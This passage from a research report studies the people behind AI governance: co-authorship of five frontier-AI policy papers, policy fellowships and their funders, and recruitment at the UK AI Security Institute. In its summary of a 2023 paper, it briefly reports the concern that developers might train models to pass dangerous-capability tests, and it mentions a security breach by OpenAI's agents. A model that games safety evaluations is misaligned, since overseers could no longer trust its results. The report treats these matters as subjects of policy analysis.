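| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 21 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | 22 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
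| Chan and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 131 | | 40 | 25 | 60 | 0 | 6 |

The count uses each author's first listed employer. Google, Microsoft and Cohere count as labs, policy nonprofits as think tanks, and university research centres as universities. "Other" covers a law firm, a chip maker, two small companies and a nonprofit that does technical safety research.

The rule that counts university centres as universities affects the figures most. Twelve of the 2020 authors worked at centres that do much the same work as a think tank: Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (where GovAI began) and two centres at Cambridge. Counting these twelve as think tank staff would raise the think tank figure for that paper from 6 to 18 and cut the university figure to 23. The first-employer rule can also put the same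 person in different categories on different papers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI first in 2020, fourth in 2023 and not at all in 2024, so she counts as lab staff only on the 2020 paper.

The institution figures look more varied than they are because they count parts of the same university separately. The 15 entries on the computing power paper include four parts of Cambridge and two of Oxford, so counting each university once leaves 11.

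OpenAI and Google supplied 37 of the 40 lab names on these papers. Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere supplied one each, and Meta none. The absence of public bodies is weaker evidence of who was involved, because civil servants rarely sign proposals that their ministers haven't endorsed. Officials could have attended the workshops behind these papers without being listed as authors.

### Authors who appear more than once

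The 131 names belong to 101 people. Of these, 82 appear once and 19 appear on two or more papers:

- **Five papers:** Markus Anderljung
- **Four:** Shahar Avin, Gillian Hadfield
- **Three:** Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe
- **Two:** Haydn Belfield, Emma Bluemke, Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Lewis Ho, Sara Hooker, Noam Kolt, Girish Sastry, Divya Siddarth, Robert Trager, Adrian Weller, Jess Whittlestone

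Fourteen of the 19 had been on the 2020 paper. Those 14 make up 10 of the 19 authors on the computing power paper, but only 6 of 21 and 7 of 24 on the two papers from 2023, and 2 of 8 on the one from 2025. The other 45 authors from 2020 are not on any of the four later papers. These projects therefore had a stable core, but most people who joined one were not part of it.

The 2023 regulation and evaluation papers share seven authors, and each thanks four more of the other's authors for feedback. This means that 11 of the evaluation paper's 21 authors either co-wrote the regulation paper or commented on it.

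Anderljung is on every paper, so all 101 people are connected, and any two are at most two steps apart. This follows from one person's publication record, so it reveals little about the other 100. Avin and Hadfield would still connect the network without Anderljung, but removing Hadfield as well would disconnect the 2025 paper from the rest.

Repeated co-authorship may not mean close collaboration when papers have this many authors. Newman's weighting scores each shared paper as 1 divided by one less than its number of authors. Anderljung and Avin share four papers, but their tie has a strength of only 1/58 + 1/20 + 1/23 + 1/18, or about 0.17. Two people who wrote a single paper with five others would have a tie of about the same strength.

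### Where eight of them went

GovAI's team page, as of late November 2026, gives current posts for six of the repeat authors. The latest posts below for Bengio and Sastry come from the contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Staff pages can lag behind a move, so the last column shows the post each organisation most recently listed.

| Author | Employer on the papers | Latest listed post |
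|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | Future of Humanity Institute (2020), GovAI (2023–2025) | Principal Researcher, GovAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila and University of Montreal (2020–2024) | The same two, and the nonprofit LawZero |
| Allan Dafoe | Future of Humanity Institute (2020), Google DeepMind (2023) | Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Future of Humanity Institute (2020), OpenAI (2023) | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute, and AI adviser to the Prime Minister |
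| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI (2020–2024), also Institute for Law & AI (2024) | Director of Research, Institute for Law & AI |
| Girish Sastry | OpenAI (2020, 2024) | Independent |
| Robert Trager | GovAI (2023), Oxford (2024) | International Governance Lead, GovAI |
| Jess Whittlestone | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2023) | Senior Adviser on AI Policy, the same centre |

Four of the eight people listed a lab as their affiliation on at least one paper, and only Dafoe still works at a lab. Leung moved to government, O'Keefe to a think tank, and Sastry now works independently. Eight prominent people are too few to estimate a rate of movement, but the moves went in both directions.

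In 2020, Anderljung, Dafoe and Leung all gave the Future of Humanity Institute as their employer. On the evaluation paper three years later, they listed GovAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI respectively. The three were former colleagues, though a network of institutions would show their co-authorship as new ties between a think tank and two labs. The institute's other two authors from 2020 have also moved. Carina Prunkl is at Inria, the French national computing institute, and Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

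GovAI appears to be the main link between the institutions. Its page lists at least 18 of the 101 authors as staff, affiliates or board members. The regulation paper's six lead authors all have a recorded tie to GovAI. Five are on the page today, and the sixth, the economist Anton Korinek, named GovAI among his employers in 2023. Affiliates are not employees, and some of these ties may have begun after the paper came out, but the labs, think tanks and universities named for those six people are still more connected than they appear.

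### What the 2023 papers proposed

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or weapons design, and for the tendency to use them harmfully. The results would inform decisions about whether to train a model, release it or tighten its security. They urged governments to set up formal reporting of the results, require outside audits of highly capable models and include such tests in the rules on release. They also warned that developers might train models to pass the tests, which would then stop measuring risk.

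Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation by the labs would probably not be enough. They said regulation needs three things: processes for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to enforce compliance. The strongest enforcement option was to require a government licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

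A licensing proposal that lab staff helped to write fits both explanations of close ties. On the scarcity view, people with inside knowledge of the models recognised the danger and asked for limits on their own employers. On the capture view, a licence protects companies large enough to obtain one. The paper itself says that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and it suggests public support to lower compliance costs for smaller companies.

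It also discusses regulatory capture. Regulators need expertise from the technological frontier, where private companies often operate, so rules that draw on that expertise may favour those companies. It recommends detailed input from academia and civil society before any of the proposals take effect, and institutions that can limit private influence. The passage does not mention that seven of the paper's authors worked at labs.

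Neither paper has a separate conflict-of-interest statement on its title page or in its acknowledgements, so readers must infer possible conflicts from the list of employers. The regulation paper does disclose that Yonadav Shavit, listed under Harvard, did the work as a contractor for OpenAI.

### What it takes to be an author

Three of the five papers have notes that qualify what being listed as an author means. Some people listed on the 2020 paper contributed through a workshop in April 2019 or later discussions. For the regulation paper, giving detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft could count as a contribution. Both papers say that being listed does not imply agreement with everything in them, although the 2020 note makes an exception for its lead authors. Sastry and colleagues report that they "vary significantly in their views" on which of their policy options, if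 any, would be desirable.

A person's name on one of these papers is therefore weak evidence of what they believed. Anderljung and colleagues list some of their disagreements. Some of them would have defined frontier AI by whether a project aims at new and broad capabilities, rather than by how dangerous a model could be, which is hard to judge in advance.

The same notes identify lead authors, which gives some idea of who shaped the text. Lab staff are better represented among the leads than further down the list:

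| | Lead authors at labs | Other authors at labs |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | 2 of 5 | 13 of 54 |
| Anderljung and colleagues | 3 of 6 | 4 of 18 |
| Sastry and colleagues | 3 of 8 | 2 of 11 |
| Total | 8 of 19 (42%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |

OpenAI staff held seven of the eight lead places that went to people at labs. The notes on the regulation paper list three leads whose contribution included writing and research, and three who edited and gave detailed input. Two of the three writers, Leung and O'Keefe, were at OpenAI, and the third was Anderljung.

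The numbers are small, and Brundage and O'Keefe each count twice among the eight. Knowing a lead author's employer also doesn't tell us whether the company saw a draft, asked for changes or disliked the result. The notes do rule out the idea that lab employees merely lent their names to papers that academics and think tanks had written.

### Writing teams without lab staff

In the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, none of the 33 writers lists a lab as an affiliation. Fifteen are at universities, 12 are at think tanks and other research nonprofits, including GovAI, and one is at a public body, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Bengio chaired the edition, and governments commissioned the report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

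Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 18 industry organisations that reviewed the text. The UK AI Security Institute supplied nine members of the secretariat. According to the report, the writing team had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which may be why it could involve governments and companies so openly, since a summary of evidence does not commit them to a licensing regime.

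Five of its 34 writers, counting the chair, come from the group of 101: Bengio, Prunkl, Sastry, Elizabeth Seger and Charlotte Stix. Another ten, including Anderljung, Brundage, Dafoe and Whittlestone, were among its 71 informal reviewers. The team also includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. Both are well-known sceptics of the more alarming forecasts about AI.

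Bengio links several of these efforts. He sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) with Tse and Tegan Maharaj, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper. The other 11 members included an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that several labs founded) and four people at Chinese institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, lists him as co-chair in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

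The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, works largely outside this circle. In its report *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) treat concentrated power as the main harm and questions about hypothetical worlds as a distraction from it. The regulation paper focuses instead on which models could become dangerous, and treats concentrated market power as a possible side effect of licensing.

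*Artificial Power* has three authors and credits 51 people for contributions and feedback. These contributors come from trade unions, civil liberties groups, universities and anti-monopoly campaigns, and none lists a lab as an employer. Only one of them, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, is among the 101 authors. She was at the consultancy Adelard in 2020 and at AI Now by 2025. Another contributor, Andrew Strait, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so even this report had a link to a government testing institute.

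The contrast between three authors and 59 is partly due to different conventions about who is listed as an author. If AI Now had counted detailed feedback as authorship, its report might have had more than 50 authors from dozens of organisations, and a co-authorship network would show AI Now as a major hub. As published, the report adds three links between colleagues at one institute. Studies that use only author lists will therefore make critics of the labs look more isolated than they are.

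### A small pool or a closed circle?

The five papers were chosen because they are well known and have authors from several institutions, so the set was bound to include people working together across sectors. The papers show that such a group existed and that some of its members kept writing together for five years, but not that most proposals for AI rules came from similar groups. Testing that would require a list of every paper that proposed such rules in the period, including those from a single institution.

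The overlap between author lists gives a clue to how many people the organisers were choosing from. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. If the two author lists from 2023, with 21 and 24 names, had been random draws from one pool of experts, their seven shared names would imply a pool of 21 × 24 / 7, or 72 people. Across all ten pairs of the five papers, the estimates range from 72 to 236.

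These figures are almost certainly too low, because organisers invite people they know rather than choosing at random, which raises the overlap and makes the pool look smaller. A high overlap can therefore mean that few people had the expertise, or that many did but organisers kept inviting the same ones. AI Now's contributors show that plenty of other people had views on AI policy, but most of them specialise in subjects such as labour, competition or civil rights. Author lists don't show how many of these people could also have written about testing frontier models but were never invited.

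## How do fellowships and shared funders move people between these organisations?

Many newcomers now enter AI policy through fellowships, which combine a temporary paid post with training and a mentor. GovAI, IAPS, the Horizon Institute for Public Service in Washington and the Talos Network in Europe together have room for about 230 fellows a year, according to their latest announced figures. At least three of the four have taken money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

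### From grant to job

Usually, a foundation gives a nonprofit a grant to run the fellowship and the nonprofit pays the fellows, so the organisation where a fellow works may get months of free labour. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers $18,000 for three months of full-time work, or $24,000 for senior fellows. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, hosts Talos fellows for four to six months and explains in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that Talos covers the cost.

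The fellow then works with a mentor. IAPS asks fellows about their preferences, but mentors make the final choice, so people already in the field select newcomers both at admission and at matching. Outside organisations can also supply the work. GovAI has used projects from the UK AI Security Institute and from two of its funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, for the non-research track of its London fellowship.

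A fellowship project can lead directly to a job. IAPS published individual outcomes for its first twelve fellows, who finished in October 2024. Three of them did their projects with The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, and then joined its staff. Caroline Jeanmaire, who supervised one of the three there, was a mentor for the 2026 cohort.

Some former fellows go on to select and train others. John Halstead joined GovAI as a research scholar, a one-year visiting post, then took a longer-term research position and is now its director of research. Nicole Wong was a fellow at another programme, Pivotal, and now co-runs GovAI's fellowships, according to her GovAI staff profile, *Nicole Wong*. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot recalls that before co-founding Horizon he spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, then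 helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder and later incubated Horizon.

Many people do more than one fellowship. Calvin Duff spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, did a winter fellowship at GovAI and then became a senior fellow at IAPS, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay's online analysis of 647 alumni profiles from nine programmes, found that 139 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Adding up the programmes' success figures would therefore count some people twice.

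Clay also found 13 links between GovAI and ERA (another fellowship programme), nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. The nine IAPS links seem inconsistent with the rest of the data, in which only four IAPS alumni had done any other fellowship. Either the IAPS list was incomplete or some people account for more than one link.

### GovAI

GovAI runs the largest of the four programmes. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its three-month seasonal fellowships began in London in January and July, and in Washington for the first time in October.

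The report's main text counts 81 seasonal fellows, 125% more than the year before, which implies 36 in 2024. The director's opening note counts 74 people in the "full-time" fellowship. GovAI doesn't explain the difference. The other seven may have been part-time, but that is a guess.

Applications to GovAI rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. If all of them were for seasonal fellowships, GovAI accepted about one applicant in 269 in 2024 and one in 222 in 2025. Plenty of people want to work in AI governance, but many of these applicants may have known little about advanced AI, so a shortage of people who already understand it could still explain the close ties between these organisations. With so many applicants for each place, GovAI's selection team has a real say in who gets the chance to learn.

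About 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ends. This figure must come from earlier, smaller cohorts, since the 2025 fellows had finished less than a year before GovAI wrote the report in early 2026. At the same rate, the 81 fellows of 2025 would add about 49 people to the field.

GovAI names some of the places where its 2025 fellows went:

- **Government:** the UK AI Security Institute
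- **Think tanks and nonprofits:** the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Law & AI, and the Safe AI Forum
- **Industry:** Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum

The director's note adds the US Senate as a destination for alumni of GovAI's programmes. No destination is listed with a number, so the list doesn't show whether more fellows took long-term roles at labs or in governments. The 60% may also leave out some people at labs, because GovAI describes the remaining 40% as mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, and counts "AI safety more broadly" among the other fields. A former fellow on a lab's technical safety team could therefore be in either group.

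GovAI may be able to answer this question, because it has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers. It plans to use the database to improve outreach, selection and career support, but the annual report gives no totals from it. Clay estimates that roughly 4.5% of alumni across all nine programmes, or around 30 people, worked at the leading labs. This excludes anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team, where many alumni of safety fellowships would be expected to go, so the full share is probably higher.

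GovAI also supported 15 research scholars in 2025. Scholars who left that year went to the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Others went on secondments, which a table of career moves would not show. These were to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology or to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, where two scholars supported the Strategic Foresight Unit.

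Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, founded GovAI and was its first director. Jade Leung, now at the UK AI Security Institute, helped to found and lead it. Both are still affiliates. Of the 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows GovAI lists, four work at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe. Another, Michael Aird, directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders. Affiliates may do very little for an organisation, so these ties are better evidence of acquaintance than of influence.

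The other funders that GovAI names for 2025 are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors. GovAI doesn't say how much each gave.

### IAPS, Horizon and Talos

IAPS's record for 2024 is small but complete, covering twelve people. Seven went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, including one at GovAI and one on a further fellowship at RAND. One joined Microsoft, and none went to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Three had posts with public bodies (the US cybersecurity agency, the UK technology department and the UN disarmament office), and at least two of them were continuing work they already had. The last was looking for a role in UK AI policy.

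These were first jobs and plans, not positions a year later. IAPS now expects to take up to 45 fellows in a round. It names employers of past fellows, such as RAND and the Institute for Progress, but doesn't say how many people each one hired. More than half of its last cohort extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks.

Horizon's fellowship lasts longer and leads more directly into government. It trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies part-time for about ten weeks, then helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. It pays them between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year for the next one or two years, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Fellows who stay for two years can spend one at a think tank and the other in government.

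Statements about how many fellows stay in policy have become vaguer as the programme has grown. An early assessment by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. A 2026 job advert from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, mentions only "a large majority". The advert also says that every fellow finds a placement, but this is weaker evidence of demand than it would be in ordinary hiring because hosts don't have to pay the salary.

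Some Horizon fellows come straight from big AI companies. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked whether this gave the companies undue influence, Zwetsloot replied that former employees don't necessarily support their old companies, and some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

Talos gives about 50 people a year an eight-week reading course and a week in Brussels, and pays for the strongest to work at a host organisation. *Support Talos AI policy placements*, Talos Network's November 2025 fundraising appeal, reports that 58 of 83 alumni (70%) had moved into AI policy or safety roles since 2022. Their employers include the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, the OECD and RAND Europe. The appeal also mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people, so the 83 may leave out recent graduates or people whose jobs Talos couldn't trace.

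| Programme | Latest intake | Outcome it reports |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | About 100 planned for 2026 | About 60% in a longer-term AI governance role after a year |
| IAPS | Up to 45 in spring 2027 | No rate; individual outcomes for 12 fellows in 2024 |
| Horizon | 35 in 2026 | All placed; "a large majority" stay in policy and public service |
| Talos | About 50 a year | 70% moved into AI policy or safety roles |

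These figures don't show which programme works best, because they measure different things. GovAI checks after a year and counts only governance work, Talos sets no fixed interval and includes safety work, and Horizon covers technologies besides AI. Clay's own estimate is that 80% of alumni across all nine programmes work in AI safety, but this rests on quick judgements about what counts.

The figures also don't measure what the fellowships caused. A programme that accepts one applicant in 222 will probably choose people who would have found good jobs anyway. A reader of Talos's appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. The Horizon fellows interviewed by Founders Pledge all said the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but people who have just received a fellowship are likely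 to speak well of it. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more convincing, but none of the four programmes includes one with its figures.

### Coefficient Giving and its ties to Anthropic

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion. It has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Grants that Coefficient Giving arranges can therefore appear in public records under Good Ventures' name.

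The programmes depend on this money to different degrees. It has historically made up most of Talos's budget. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, US tax filings show. Good Ventures was the largest, with $11.8 million, or 39%, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. But donors can still influence the field by deciding which programmes to support and how large they become, and a foundation worried about catastrophic risks may prefer programmes whose staff share that worry. Horizon's fellows have worked on a broader range of issues than this would suggest, including technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity.

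In Europe, relying on one funder has made it harder to place people in government. Talos says that some public institutions are sensitive about who pays their external fellows, and that rules can prevent them from accepting staff funded entirely by one American donor. It set out to raise €200,000 from other sources, mainly for government placements. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026), published in July, lists a $129,000 grant to Talos, a small part of Talos's projected annual budget of €2.5 million. The institute is an American nonprofit that has also hosted Talos fellows.

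Critics of Open Philanthropy paid most attention to its links with Anthropic. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance grants, Luke Muehlhauser, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also had links with OpenAI, including a $30 million grant for safety work in 2017, which came with no shares.

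Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. These statements answer the charge of personal profit, but a less obvious conflict remains. If Anthropic's shares rise, there is more money to give away, including to people who write about how governments should regulate Anthropic.

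### Politico's investigation in 2023

Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made these links widely known. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

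Some critics objected to the ideas they thought the fellows would bring. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Others objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows.

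Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said Horizon had no policy goals and didn't select fellows for belief in long-term risks or steer them to particular offices. Both men pointed out that other groups also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Spokespeople for Blumenthal and Senator Martin Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The article quotes no fellows.

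In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which complicates the denials about selection. It also promised ideological diversity and said that candidates didn't need any particular worldview. This is consistent with a programme that attracted like-minded people without requiring them to agree.

The debate over licensing shows why it was hard to tell whose interests the network served. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, and so had several experts at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was the lab closest to the network's funder, so if the network had simply passed on that lab's wishes, it would have argued against licensing. Levine also argued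 that licensing would cost the big labs most and so help smaller rivals, while Raji and others expected the opposite.

The investigation established that funded fellows had access. At least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy described the job as including drafting legislation. The investigation didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill, and Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. People on both sides agreed that fellows had this access because Washington had too few staff who understood technology.

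### What has changed since

Horizon is much larger than it was in 2023. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows, including some at the White House, and was training another 35. TechCongress, a similar programme that places technologists only in Congress, lists a 2026 cohort of 15 in *Where They're Serving*. More is also known about Horizon's funding. In 2023, Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot wouldn't say what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. The tax filings now give at least a partial answer to both questions.

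GovAI has also expanded into Washington, and it trains serving officials as well as newcomers. Its part-time US policy course is free and takes five hours a week for 12 weeks. Participants come from government and think tanks and keep their jobs, so the connections they make would not appear in a count of career moves.

Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary because government offices would have their own permanent experts. All four programmes have instead grown or plan to grow. Governments may still need more experts than they can hire, but programmes also tend to expand when donors offer more money, and donors may offer much more in future.

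In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list their shares on the stock market. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the money. Many of the donors would be Anthropic staff. Groups that hope to benefit remember the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, which led to clawbacks of grants from its charitable fund, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

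If the listings go as planned, lab shares could pay for a growing part of the training of people who later advise governments about labs. So far, Coefficient Giving's grantees do scrutinise AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so a similar investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of the grantees' independence.

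## Where do staff of the UK AI Security Institute come from, and where do they go?

Fellows who reach the UK AI Security Institute from GovAI or Talos join colleagues from AI labs, universities, the intelligence agencies and the ordinary civil service. The institute names its leaders and gives its approximate size, but it doesn't appear to publish how many staff came from each kind of employer or where people go when they leave. According to public biographies, former lab staff have held several of the main scientific posts, while every director has come from government.

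### From one researcher to more than 100

The institute began in June 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. At the time, only one of DSIT's about 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, and he had three years' experience, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Eleven weeks later, the team included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three safety research groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

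| Date | Technical researchers or staff | Combined years in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | Not stated | Over 50 |
| October 2023 | Not stated | 150 |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not stated |
| Mid-2026 | Over 100 | Not stated |

*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) describes the team's combined years of experience as its core performance measure. If the 23 researchers accounted for all 168 years, they averaged about 7.3 years each. Few organisations besides the labs had worked on the most advanced models for that long, so the measure rewarded hiring from labs and their close collaborators. Experience in other fields, such as testing medicines, would not have counted.

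Personal contacts helped with recruitment. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that AI researchers there had been urging people they knew to join, and that others had promoted the taskforce's work to company leaders. A new public body without a reputation may have few better ways to find specialists, but hiring through contacts mostly reaches people who already know someone in the field.

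By mid-2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, according to its *About* page. Its policy, operations and strategy staff came from the Prime Minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the total workforce as roughly 100, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's figure unless the newspaper counted only technical staff.

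### The scientists

Jade Leung has worked in all three sectors that this report covers. She wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance, helped found and lead GovAI, and then led OpenAI's governance work. She joined the taskforce in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following spring. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

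Jade Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that has little in common with the 2023 body of the same name. She also has a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

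The taskforce's announcement of her appointment mentioned OpenAI and her thesis but not GovAI. GovAI's team page still listed her two former jobs in late November 2026, nearly two months after she left them.

Before joining the institute, Geoffrey Irving co-led a team at Google Brain that worked on proving theorems with neural networks, then led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth recalls that a potential recruit in July 2023 doubted the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving joined in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. Hogarth immediately advertised more vacancies by naming him and other senior researchers.

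In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for leaving industry. He thought safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought he could have more influence at the institute, because technical work close to policy had even fewer senior researchers than safety work in general. All but one of the many people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice.

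He had a more personal reason too. Safety research at a lab can also speed up AI development, and although he thought the benefits often outweighed this, the trade-off made him uneasy. He believed most people at labs meant well but faced constant commercial pressure to put speed before caution.

The post supports the scarcity explanation, since Irving moved partly because people with his skills were so rare in government. It also describes him leaving the labs with reservations about how they operate. But the post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so a favourable account of the move is expected, and the institute's website has no equivalent page about researchers who considered joining but stayed at a lab.

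Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined at about the same time to lead research on AI's effects on society. He had started working with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. He would count as a lab recruit only if an analyst considered his whole career rather than his last main employer.

### The officials

The founding director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office, where he led the domestic policy team. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he had previously worked on Brexit and on COVID strategy, and before that was a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI. A year later the government chose him to lead the new AI Taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*,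 2026).

His successor as head of the institute, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He served as interim director for about a year, then returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Three of the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board also held senior national security posts. Only one, Paul Christiano, had a stated background at a lab, having run a team at OpenAI.

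Henry de Zoete took over as director in August 2026. He had been a political adviser in the Department for Education and had founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. As the Prime Minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, he led the work to set up the institute. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, also lists a visiting fellowship at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and investments in more than 100 unnamed start-ups.

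He had returned to government that March as a part-time adviser in DSIT. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked the department whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else. The department didn't answer either question, but said the appointment followed civil service recruitment rules.

Nate Burnikell already worked at the institute when UKTN reported that he would be joining it as chief strategy officer, alongside de Zoete. He had been there since the taskforce, where he was head of safety, and had become deputy director of the institute's research unit, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. A database built from news reports would have recorded his internal promotion as a hire from another part of government.

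The institute was part of DSIT, which the government had abolished by August 2026. The government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists the institute under the Cabinet Office.

### Twelve senior people

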